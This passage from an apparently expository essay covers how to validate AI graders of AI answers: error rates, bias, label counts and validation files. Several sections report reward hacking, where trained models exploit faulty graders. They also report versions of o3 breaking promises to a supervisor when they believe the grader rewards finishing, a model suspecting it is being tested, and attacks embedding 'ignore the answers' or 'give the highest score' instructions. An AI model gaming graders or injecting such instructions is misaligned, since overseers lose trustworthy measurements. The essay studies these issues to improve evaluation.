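The study covers one fairly small model, and the artificial answers were easier to check than ordinary prose because they repeated the checklist's wording. Haiku also gave no usable verdict on 30 of the 210 answers. With a pass mark of five claims, it made the right decision on 93% of the answers it scored, but on only 80% of all 210 if every unusable reply counts as a wrong decision. A developer who reports only the 93% figure makes the grader look better than it would be in use.

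Other models have made the same kind of mistake. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, by AICET, a group at the National University of Singapore, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty computer programs and then judged whether the feedback was correct. Most approved nearly all of it, including the feedback that was wrong. Models with high ratings for general ability were not reliably better at finding errors in the feedback.

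### Graders that depart from their rubric

A grader can also agree with people even if its verdicts depend little on the rubric. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested for this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions people had asked chatbots. The graders compared two answers, scored the comparison on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. If the verdict follows from the five scores, a formula should be able to predict it from them.

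For GPT-4o-mini, the best formula left 26% of the variation in overall verdicts unexplained. For a version of DeepSeek-R1, the unexplained share was about 71% when the model reasoned before answering and 87% to 90% when it did not. The graders also hardly distinguished between most of the criteria, and conciseness had little effect on their overall verdicts.

Some of the unexplained share may be legitimate. The prompt told graders to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject, so correctness might count for more in a mathematics question than in a request for a poem. A formula with the same weights for every question would miss that. But all the graders had the same instructions, so different weights are unlikely to explain why 26% was unexplained for one grader and 90% for another. Before reporting a "safety" score from such a grader, a company should therefore check that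 the score reflects more than a general impression of the answer. The four models are old, so the percentages may not apply to current graders, but the test is easy to repeat.

The benchmark's final ranking hides the problem. Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into wins and losses, then fits ratings like those used in chess. After this step, Feuer and colleagues could explain nearly 100% of the variation with the same formula. The conversion averaged out the disagreements between the verdicts and the rubric without resolving them, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that the graders applied the criteria.

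### Questions with more than one defensible answer

Some answers have no single correct score, because the rubric is vague or reasonable people disagree. Comparing a grader with gold labels assumes that every answer has one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this assumption can lead a developer to choose the wrong grader.

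Suppose ten people judge whether a comment is toxic. Three think it clearly is, three think it clearly isn't, and four think either answer is reasonable. If they have to choose one answer and those four all choose "not toxic", the gold label is "not toxic" by seven votes to three. But seven of the ten consider "toxic" a reasonable description, so a company that wants to remove anything most people could reasonably call toxic should remove this comment. Validating a grader against the gold label would count removing the comment as an error and leaving it up as correct.

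Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters for every answer they consider reasonable, rather than just one. They used both methods to choose among five commercial models for grading the toxicity of comments. The usual method picked a grader that performed 34% worse than the one their method picked. The later published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models and reports a maximum loss of 31%. Both figures are worst cases, and the loss should be small where people rarely see two reasonable answers, as with most arithmetic.

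Adding more raters would reduce random error, but the undecided people in the example would still be in the "not toxic" column.

### Where AI graders do well

AI graders do best when the task defines a good answer clearly. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) reports how five models marked several kinds of university and school physics work. The three that could read images marked the plots. The table gives the range of rank correlations with human marks, where 1 means the same order from best to worst and 0 means no relation.

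| Work | Number | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| University exam questions, no solution supplied | 771 | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| School and textbook questions, no solution supplied | 1,151 | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| The same questions, correct solution supplied | 1,151 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| The same questions, false solution supplied | 1,151 | 0.59 to 0.74 |
| Scientific plots | 1,400 | 0.84 to 0.91 |
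| Sets of five short essays, no guidance supplied | 55 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

The models could check a calculation against the laws of physics, or a plot for sensible axes and labels. Supplying a solution cut the number of wrong but plausible numerical answers that all five gave full marks from 13 to 2. But it also made them stricter about correct answers in an unexpected form, and the number of fully correct answers that all five marked as zero rose from 9 to 12. In one case without a solution, they had rejected 9.361 yards where the textbook gave 9.4. The direction of a grader's errors can therefore depend on the prompt, so we should not assume that Haiku's leniency on Zhu's checklists is typical of every set-up.

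The models also relied too heavily on the solution they were given. When Yeadon and colleagues supplied a false one, the average error of the five models' combined marks rose from 13% to 32% of the available marks. A single wrong entry in a developer's answer key could cause good answers to be marked wrong, and using several models would not necessarily help, because they can all follow the same wrong entry.

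The models' very poor results on the essays don't establish that they judged badly, because the five human markers produced no dependable ranking for them to match. The markers' rank correlation with one another averaged 0.05, which was no better than the models' results. Most scripts received similar marks, which makes them hard to rank, and the markers applied different standards.

The essays also show that calibration can reduce a grader's error even when the grader can't tell better answers from worse ones. Yeadon and colleagues gave the models five sample scripts with their human marks. The average error of the models' combined marks fell from 13.4 to 3.2 marks out of 100, well below the 6.8 marks by which two human markers typically differed. The rank correlation with the human marks was still only 0.03. The models had learned what marks people usually give, and a grader that gave every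 script the average mark would also have had a small error. A developer who calibrates a grader should therefore also check that it ranks better answers above worse ones.

The results for exam, school and textbook questions are among the few here that concern answers written by AI systems, in this case GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models often made simple mistakes, such as giving an answer ten times too large. Current models make fewer such mistakes, and the mistakes that remain may be harder for a grader to find.

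## Two conditions that human testing did not face

Researchers first justified AI graders the same way they had justified essay engines, by showing that their scores agreed with people's. Chehbouni and colleagues call this evidence convergent validity. Perelman writes in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that it proved "insufficient" for essay scoring.

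A developer wants to rely on the grader for answers that nobody has scored yet. To get there from a trial against human scores, the argument needs three premises:

1. The human scores in the trial deserve trust.
2. The answers the grader will score later resemble the ones in the trial.
3. The people or systems it grades do not adapt to it faster than somebody checks it.

If the first premise is false, the grader agrees with a bad standard, and if the second is false, the trial measured the grader's accuracy on the wrong answers. The third is a special case of the second, but it needs separate attention because a change aimed at a grader's weak points does far more damage than a random one.

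### The premises in essay scoring

Human scores of essays deserve moderate trust. Trained readers disagree and can share a prejudice, but each can read and understand the whole essay, and an expert can settle a dispute in a few minutes. The second premise also holds fairly well, because next year's seventh-graders will write much like this year's, and Texas retrains its engine on the current year's answers anyway.

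Coaching threatens the third premise. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes how candidates for Pearson's English test memorise templates, ready-made essays with gaps for the topic. ETS researchers had studied similar filler, which they call shell language, in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy* (Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues, 2013). Pearson built a detector that compares each essay with a list of known templates. In a test on 106 essays, it caught 32 of the 55 that relied heavily on templates and flagged none of the other 51.

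When Pearson put the detector into use, the share of essays it flagged jumped and then fell steadily. People on online forums had noticed that the "algorithm had changed", and candidates had switched to new templates. Each later version of the detector produced another jump, then another decline over the following months. Human readers could not reliably catch what the detector missed, since two of them agreed only 77% of the time on whether an essay used a template. They often gave a template the benefit of the doubt until they had seen the same sentences several times.

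Pearson still kept up because it could update its list in the months candidates needed to adapt. Some of the adaptation was welcome, as candidates began to learn from online videos that a template alone would not get a high score and that they had to address the question in correct English.

Coaching for American state tests also works slowly. Schools have much stronger reasons to raise their scores on these tests than on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the government gives to a sample of pupils. If state scores rise faster than NAEP scores, researchers call the difference score inflation. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* found considerable inflation in several states. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared the two kinds of test from 2009 to 2024 and found that state scores gained about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores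 every two years. That would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Some of the difference may be real learning of material that only the state test covers. Whatever the cause, a second test every two years is enough to reveal a drift of this size.

### Answers written for the grader

Unlike e-rater, an AI grader receives its instructions and the answer as one stretch of text, so it can mistake part of an answer for instructions.

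Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, exploited this with a program that gave the same reply to every question, whereas even BABEL needed keywords from the essay topic. The reply copied the layout of the grader's prompt and included an instruction to ignore the real answers, followed by a fake question with two empty answers. The grader, a GPT-4 model from 2023, tended to choose the first of two identical answers, and the researchers had put their program's label on that one. They also added a string of nonsense tuned by trial and error.

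| Benchmark | Constant reply | Best verified AI model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (wins, adjusted for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (wins) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Replies that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of the comparisons on AlpacaEval. These results come from older graders, so a developer would have to repeat the attack to learn whether it still works on a 2026 grader. But they show that a grader can agree well with people on ordinary answers and still prefer a reply that any person would immediately reject.

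### Training on the grader's verdicts

Nobody has to design such an attack if the grader supplies the reward in training. Usually, the model writes several answers to one question and the grader scores each one. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them right, and the grader accepts those two and one wrong one. The average score is 3/8, or 0.375, so each accepted answer scores 0.625 above average. Training therefore reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right ones. If the grader accepted it because of something the model can easily repeat, the model will learn to repeat it.

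Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly weaken the training signal, in proportion to:

1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate

With 10% false accepts and 20% false rejects, the signal is 0.7 times as strong and the model learns more slowly. In one study, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of the questions, and the model still improved from 5% to 72% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76% when the verdicts were correct. Another model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, so random errors aren't always harmless.

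Errors are much worse when something specific in an answer triggers them. When researchers made a grader accept any answer containing the word "python", the model trained with it got 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% under an accurate grader. Some graders have triggers that nobody intended. One language model tended to accept answers that opened as if careful reasoning would follow, and a model trained on its verdicts came to write just the words "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. A model may write such answers so rarely before training that a trial comparing the grader with human scorers never includes one.

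The damage is usually less obvious than that. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking its answers against a list of criteria. Three stronger models from different companies rechecked the answers but did not influence the training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the three on 83% of the criteria, a rate a developer might have considered acceptable.

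During training, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit. The share of these new credits that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% at first to 65% by the end. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% with no upward trend. The three checkers are also AI models and could share mistakes, but the count is cautious because it includes only credits that all three rejected. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising.

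Pupils take years to inflate a state's scores and months to change templates, whereas this model learned to exploit its grader within a few hundred steps of one training run.

The second premise can fail even if nobody trains the model on the grader's verdicts, because a better model makes different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a grader without reference answers rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. A trial of a grader on last year's model may therefore be weak evidence of how well it grades this year's.

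### Models that act on what they think the grader wants

Training can also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that, regardless of what its developer wanted. This is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy further on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents said that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

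| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and 13% of the time under the other belief. Under the first belief it would have done very well on an honesty test, but the result would have been a poor guide to its behavior under a different grader or none. These were unfinished versions of a 2025 model, and the finished product had further training, but the effect grew during the training run. In a separate experiment, training another model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

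Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues show that GPT-5.5 chose the code style that users prefer because it thought the choice was a test.

### Graders that are related to what they grade

AI graders often score answers written by the same model, by another model from the same company, or by a model trained on the grader's own writing, whereas no exam candidate is a copy of the person grading the exam.

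Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. A model may rank its own answer first because it is the best, so the researchers compared each model's ranking of its own answer with the other seven models' rankings of that answer. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The table shows five of the eight models.

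| Model | Average rank from all eight models | Rivals it ranked below itself | Places higher than the others ranked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.9 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.4 | 93.7% | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.3 | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6 | 56.8% | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 18.8% | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answers first, but most of the other models also ranked them first, and its bias was smaller than that of either GPT model. Qwen 3.8 27B usually ranked its own answers near the bottom, but still slightly higher than the other models did. Telling the models who had written each answer reduced the average bias slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so hiding the names does not fix the problem. Removing the scoring criteria made almost no difference. Doctors have not finished checking the answers, so the study measures disagreement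 between models rather than error.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, could measure graders' errors because a program can check whether code passes a test. Eight of the twelve graders wrongly passed their own failed code more often than failed code from unrelated models. For GPT-5 the ratio was about 20 to 1, although only 3% of its verdicts were wrong. On HealthBench, where the criteria leave more to judgment, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100, but Llama 4 Maverick was harsher on its own answers than on other models'.

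The bias extends to other models from the grader's own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open models and never let a model grade its own work. Graders still gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than graders from the other families gave the same answers. The models were older and graded poorly, changing their choice more than half the time when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. The bias probably comes from familiarity, since each word of text from the grader's own family was about twice as predictable to the grader. Controlling for this predictability removed 61% of the effect.

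A developer can accidentally make a model related to its grader by training it on the grader's answers. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues trained copies of a small model, each on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had these larger models grade the copies. GPT-4o and Gemini each favoured the copy trained on its own answers. The bias was about as large as if each had given that copy 60% of the wins and the other grader had given it 40%. There was almost no bias between GPT-4o and Llama. Many companies don't disclose their training data, so an outsider may be unable to tell which graders are related to a model.

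Using several graders helps less than it seems to. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent graders they were worth is:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

When all nine graders agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent graders of that quality would almost never have all been wrong together. The same calculation for human annotators gave the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent annotators, so people share errors too, but fewer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open models are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Using models from different companies helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, graders' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family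 and 0.34 between families.

### Answers that people cannot check

The first premise fails if people can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. AI systems now write proofs and programs that few specialists could check in a reasonable time. People make mistakes even on easy material. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, have wrong reference solutions.

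Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a grader is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction for the grader's bias can reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half. A developer who would need 1,000 labels without a grader would still need at least 500 with such a grader. Developers therefore need other ways to establish which answers are right.

Computer-checked proofs offer the most assurance. The author writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step. A proof that passes is correct, however long it is and whoever wrote it. The remaining risk is that the formal theorem differs from the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that found thousands of faults, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. But a person can usually check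 a one-page statement even if the proof runs to hundreds of pages. Ordinary software tests offer much less assurance. On 28.5% of a sample of real programming tasks, an attacker found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

**Planted errors** work outside mathematics. A developer takes an answer known to be correct, inserts a mistake and checks whether the grader finds it. Inserted mistakes may be easier to find than natural ones. A strong model's remaining mistakes are mostly those it could not notice itself, and a related grader may miss them for the same reason. An answer labeled wrong may also be correct. One study built a set of supposedly wrong answers from a model's failures and found that 16.4% were correct.

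Experts with more time can check answers that an ordinary rater can't, but they will check only a few. If experts spend a day on each of 50 bad answers and find that the grader passed five, its false-accept rate could be from about 4% to 21%. Experts may also disagree, even with more time. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two researchers compared 400 pairs of ordinary chatbot answers and agreed on only two-thirds of them.

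**Checklists** divide a long answer into claims small enough for a person to check. For *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models help language teachers, 221 practitioners reviewed the tasks and their pass-fail criteria, and rated the criteria 4.18 out of 5 for adequacy on average. However, a checklist can't penalise faults that nobody listed. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong graders with a checklist preferred a model's answers after training, while strong graders without one preferred its answers before training. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Graders also misapply checklists, most often by giving full credit when an answer meets only one of two requirements.

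**Later outcomes**, such as whether a program crashes or a forecast comes true, don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. But they can take years, and by then the developer will have replaced both the model and the grader. They also exist only for answers that somebody acted on, just as the US Navy had course grades only for the recruits it had accepted. A developer can correct for this, as the Navy's researchers did, only if it keeps the rejected answers and their scores.

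All five substitutes again depend on the second premise. A developer who tests a grader on problems with computer-checked proofs and then uses it on research plans assumes that the grader makes similar errors on both.

### The view that these are differences of degree

A test maker could reply that none of this is new. Candidates in mainland China were apparently memorising passages that e-rater overvalued long before anyone trained a model on a grader's verdicts. Human raters were never a true standard either. Chehbouni and colleagues note that researchers have for years collected human judgments of computer-written text inconsistently, often with vague instructions or none. Self-preference also has a precedent in teachers who mark their own pupils.

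This view, that the difference is only one of degree, is largely right about adaptation and shared origins. Pearson's detector and GPT-4o-mini failed in much the same way, though at very different speeds. The view is less convincing about answers that people can't check. When an engine in Massachusetts gave a good essay 0 out of 7, an assistant superintendent could settle the matter by reading the essay. If the view is right, some affordable amount of expert work should also settle a dispute over an AI system's answer, but for some answers nobody can yet say how much work that would take.

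If this view is right, AI developers can't exempt themselves from testing standards by saying their problem is unprecedented. They would have to meet the same standards on a faster schedule that depends on how quickly the model adapts. Mahmoud and colleagues rechecked their model every 25 steps with graders it had not trained on, which was often enough to see the weak grader failing. A yearly trial, like those for school tests, would have come far too late.

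Test makers would also have to accept that essay engines scoring most answers alone, as in Texas, need evidence from outside the test, such as whether pupils with higher machine scores go on to write better in their courses.

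## What a validation file for an AI grader should contain

Testing companies and medical device makers keep a written record of the evidence for each machine whose results they rely on. An AI developer could keep a similar validation file for a grader, with ten entries. Researchers and governments have so far published only parts of such a list. The table labels each entry by its support. "Established" means testing companies or medical regulators already work this way, "proposed" means researchers have published the idea for AI graders, and "inferred" means the entry follows only from what went wrong elsewhere. Developers have the best grounds for disputing the inferred entries.

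| Entry | Standing |
|---|---|
| Intended use and risk | Established for medical models |
| Gold labels and who made them | Established for exams |
| Error rates by direction and topic | Proposed |
| Severity | Established for exams |
| Attacks | Proposed for hidden instructions, otherwise inferred |
| Independence from the graded system | Inferred |
| Fixed version and anchor set | Established for human scorers, proposed for AI graders |
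| Routing to humans | Established for exams |
| Appeal | Established for exams, inferred for AI graders |
| Outside review | Established for medical models, inferred for AI graders |

### The use and the labels

Suppose a company has built an AI system that answers questions about medicines, and a grader checks whether each answer contains each required item, such as the maximum daily dose. The company first writes down a narrow question, as device makers do under V&V 40. The question might be whether the answers contain the required warnings often enough for a public release. The company also records what other evidence it will use and what harm a wrong decision could do. If pharmacists will also read a sample of the answers, the grader has less influence on the decision, and the company can rate the risk lower.

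The company should also write down what the checklist leaves out, such as whether a worried parent could understand the answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that automating grading can push evaluators towards measuring qualities a machine can score easily. It advises them to treat the choice to automate as a separate step and justify it.

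The company next records who made the gold labels, what qualified those people, whether they could see the grader's verdicts, how often they disagreed and who settled the disputes. The labelled answers should come from the system the grader will judge and include the disputed ones, because leaving those out makes a grader look better than it is. Where an item is vague, Guerdan and colleagues would have raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable. They also point out that the statistical methods for combining human labels with machine scores assume one correct label per item, so a bad label distorts the corrected results too.

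### Error rates in both directions

Developers often report only a grader's rate of agreement with people. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders from nine providers and argues that this rate overstates how well graders tell good answers from bad ones, because it includes agreement by chance. If 78% of the required items are present in the medicine answers, a grader that marked every item as present would agree with the pharmacists 78% of the time. The company should therefore report false accepts and false rejects separately.

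Suppose the grader has the error rates that Zhu measured for Claude Haiku 4.5 on checklist items, 10.4% false accepts and 0.1% false rejects, and that it passes 80% of the items. Those passes consist of nearly all the items that are present plus about a tenth of the missing ones:

pass rate = true rate × (1 − false-reject rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-accept rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

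true rate = (pass rate − false-accept rate) ÷ (1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate)

The corrected figure here is (0.80 − 0.104) ÷ 0.895, or 78%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI graders.

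Now suppose a second system's answers pass at 82%, which the company might announce as an improvement. This system writes more fluently about neighbouring points, and the grader wrongly accepts 20% of its missing items. Its true rate is (0.82 − 0.20) ÷ 0.799, or 78%, the same as the first system's. If the company had applied the first system's error rates to both, it would have put the second system at 80% and still found an improvement.

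The two systems are still not equally safe if the company uses the grader as a filter. Of the items that pass, 2.9% of the first system's and 5.5% of the second's are actually missing. Readers deciding how far to trust a pass need this figure, which depends on the system as well as the grader.

Error rates differ between systems in practice. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, estimated with Mistral Large as the grader. The last row uses a method, explained below, that combines human labels with machine scores.

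| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Corrected with the same error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Prediction-powered, with each model's own labels | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error much worse. This happened because the formula divides by 1 minus the two error rates, which magnifies every mistake when that number is small. On Gemma's biology answers it was only 0.09, so the grader was barely more likely to pass a right answer than a wrong one. Using each model's own error rates removed most of the bias, but the resulting interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful. The prediction-powered estimate had the right sign but was three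 times too large.

Fiedler recommends publishing 1 minus the two error rates for every system, with a confidence interval, and comparing these values across systems before applying the same correction to them. He treats good values as necessary but not sufficient, because in mathematics they looked acceptable but the shared correction still gave Qwen a false lead. When the values are poor, he advises developers to make a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

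The company also needs error rates for each topic. In Zhu's experiment, three of the 13 usable questions accounted for 46 of the 85 errors. A medicine grader could be reliable on headache tablets but often wrong about epilepsy drugs. Adjusting scores separately for each group of answers can help. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes a way to do this, but warns that it may not protect groups missing from the labelled data.

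### How many labels are enough

To estimate a rate within a chosen margin, with 95% confidence, a company needs about this many labels:

number = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin²

Estimating a false-accept rate near 10% to within 3 percentage points takes about 384 items (3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0009). All 384 must be bad, because a grader can falsely accept only a bad item. If 22% of the required items are missing, pharmacists would have to check about 1,730 random items to find 384 bad ones.

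If the grader accepts none of 300 bad items, the company can be fairly confident that its false-accept rate is below about 1%, because a grader with a true rate of 1% would make no errors on 300 items only about 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 bad items with no false accepts.

These numbers hold only if errors are independent, and they often aren't. Zhu's answers had about 800 missing claims, which should have given a margin of about 2 points. The actual interval ran from 5.5% to 15.5% because errors clustered in certain questions, so the 800 claims gave only about as much information as 140 independent ones. A company should spread its labels over many topics and treat 384 as a minimum.

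The uncertainty in the error rates carries over to the corrected result. The approximate variance of the corrected true rate, leaving out small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues make, is:

[P(1 − P) ÷ n + (1 − T)² × A(1 − A) ÷ b + T² × R(1 − R) ÷ g] ÷ (1 − A − R)²

P is the pass rate on n machine-graded items, and T is the corrected true rate. A and R are the false-accept and false-reject rates, which the company estimated from b bad and g good labelled items. With 10,000 graded items from each system, the raw lead of 2 points in the medicine example has a margin of 1.1 points, so it looks real. After correction using 384 bad and 384 good labelled items per system, the difference is about zero, with a margin of 1.9 points. Grading more answers by machine would hardly reduce that margin, because much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels.

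The company can label somewhat fewer items if it chooses them carefully. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten items of each kind, then label more of the kind that adds most to the uncertainty. With Zhu's error rates, that would mean labelling about two and a half missing items for every one present. Checking only the items that the grader failed would miss every false accept, since those are all among the items it passed.

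### Combining a few human labels with many machine scores

Prediction-powered inference uses a small human-labelled sample to correct the average of a large machine-graded one. Suppose the grader passes 80% of 10,000 items. Pharmacists label another 500 random items, of which the grader passes 81% and the pharmacists pass 78.5%. The grader's pass rate was 2.5 points too high on those 500, so the corrected estimate of the system's pass rate is 77.5%.

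A refined version, called PPI++, adds a weight:

estimate = human rate on the sample + weight × (machine rate on the large set − machine rate on the sample)

With a weight of 1, this gives the same 77.5%. A worthless grader gets a weight near 0, which leaves the estimate close to the pharmacists' 78.5%. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for this method, measures the benefit as an effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a grader. With Zhu's error rates and independent errors, the 500 labels would have an effective sample size of about 2,800.

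*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that prediction-powered methods gave less biased estimates and narrower intervals than the 1978 formula across a wide range of settings. But these methods need a labelled sample with the same mix of good and bad answers as the large set. Suppose the company deliberately labelled equal numbers of missing and present items. The grader would pass about 55% of them and the pharmacists 50%. Subtracting that 5-point difference from 80% would give 75%, about 3 points too low. Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because it works with any mix, as long as the error rates stay the same.

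A company with a random labelled sample from each system should therefore use a prediction-powered method, while one that has deliberately collected bad answers should use the error-rate formula. The second company still needs enough labelled answers from each system to check whether the error rates differ between systems.

Sometimes the company would get a more precise result by skipping the grader and having people judge a random sample. Lee and colleagues worked out when this happens with their correction, assuming unlimited machine grading. If a grader is equally accurate on good and bad answers, it has to be right at least 85% of the time to help. One that is right 90% of the time helps only if the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough to help on people's preferences between chatbots, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another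 benchmark.

This is a serious limit for safety testing, where a developer may expect 99% of answers to be acceptable. A grader can still help by directing people to the answers most worth checking. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends first using machine scores to organise a simple human sample, and adding further corrections only if they improve the result after counting the full cost of the evaluation. For example, pharmacists could label some answers from each band of machine scores, so that the sample doesn't consist almost entirely of easy passes.

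### Severity, attacks and related graders

If the grader gives points instead of yes or no, the company should compare the grader's average score with the experts' average on the company's own task, separately for weak and strong answers. Zhu proposes measuring how much the wording of the instructions matters by having the grader judge the same answers under different wordings. Three wordings are too few, because in simulations where the grader's true reliability across wordings was about 0.87, individual studies with three wordings mostly gave estimates from 0.67 to 0.99.

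To test for attacks, the company adds answers written to win an undeserved pass. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, tried answers containing a command to disregard the model's instructions and give the highest score. This worked on some models but not others. They suggest including such answers in the grader's training with a score of 0, then testing whether the grader rejects them.

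If the company uses the grader in training, it should run more checks, even if the grader rejects all 300 ordinary bad answers. It could pay people to attack the grader, as ETS did with e-rater, and report how many attempts they made and how many worked. During training, it could also look for phrases that become common in accepted answers.

To show the grader's independence, the company should name its developer and model family and state whether anyone trained the graded system on the grader's writing. An unrelated AI grader and human graders should also judge a sample of the same answers. Adding more AI graders is a weak substitute for human judgment, since nine models can provide only about as much information as two independent ones. If the company has to use a related grader, it should separately measure how often that grader makes false accepts on the related system's answers.

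### Versions, human review and appeals

The company should record the exact version of the model, the prompt, the settings and the software that reads the replies. The model's name is not enough, because a hosting service can change the model behind it. To guard against this, Sunkavalli had every model score the same 12 essays at the start of the study, between days and at the end. This also revealed that a provider had withdrawn one model midway, when that model returned none of the 12 scores.

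Fixing the version does not guarantee identical scores. Casabianca and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes gave the same essay different scores even at temperature zero, though a Llama model did not. The company also has to decide in advance how to count unusable replies, because that choice could raise the error rate of Zhu's grader from 4.7% to 18.3%.

An anchor set is a group of answers that the grader scores again later to check whether its scoring has changed. Test makers already have human readers rescore old answers to check whether standards have moved, a practice called trend scoring. For an AI grader, Sunkavalli's results suggest using 20 anchors to detect large changes in severity and about 100 to detect small ones. Anchors should stay out of every training set, and the company should replace some of them when the system being graded starts producing different kinds of answers.

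The company can follow the Texas model and send flagged answers and a random sample to human reviewers. It should record how often the reviewers overturn the grader in each group.

People affected by a bad score may want to appeal it, even though the AI system that was graded won't. A customer may have received a wrong dose from an answer that the grader passed, or an outside developer may think its model's place in a public ranking is unfair. The company should name somebody who can overturn a verdict and require that person to look for similar errors, as Massachusetts did after the complaint from Lowell.

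Outside reviewers need access to the grader, the labels and the prompt, and permission to submit their own answers. They should see the validation plan before anyone knows the results, a practice the FDA encourages for device makers. A reviewer who sees only the finished file can check its arithmetic but can't tell which unfavourable tests the company left out.

### One grader, four uses

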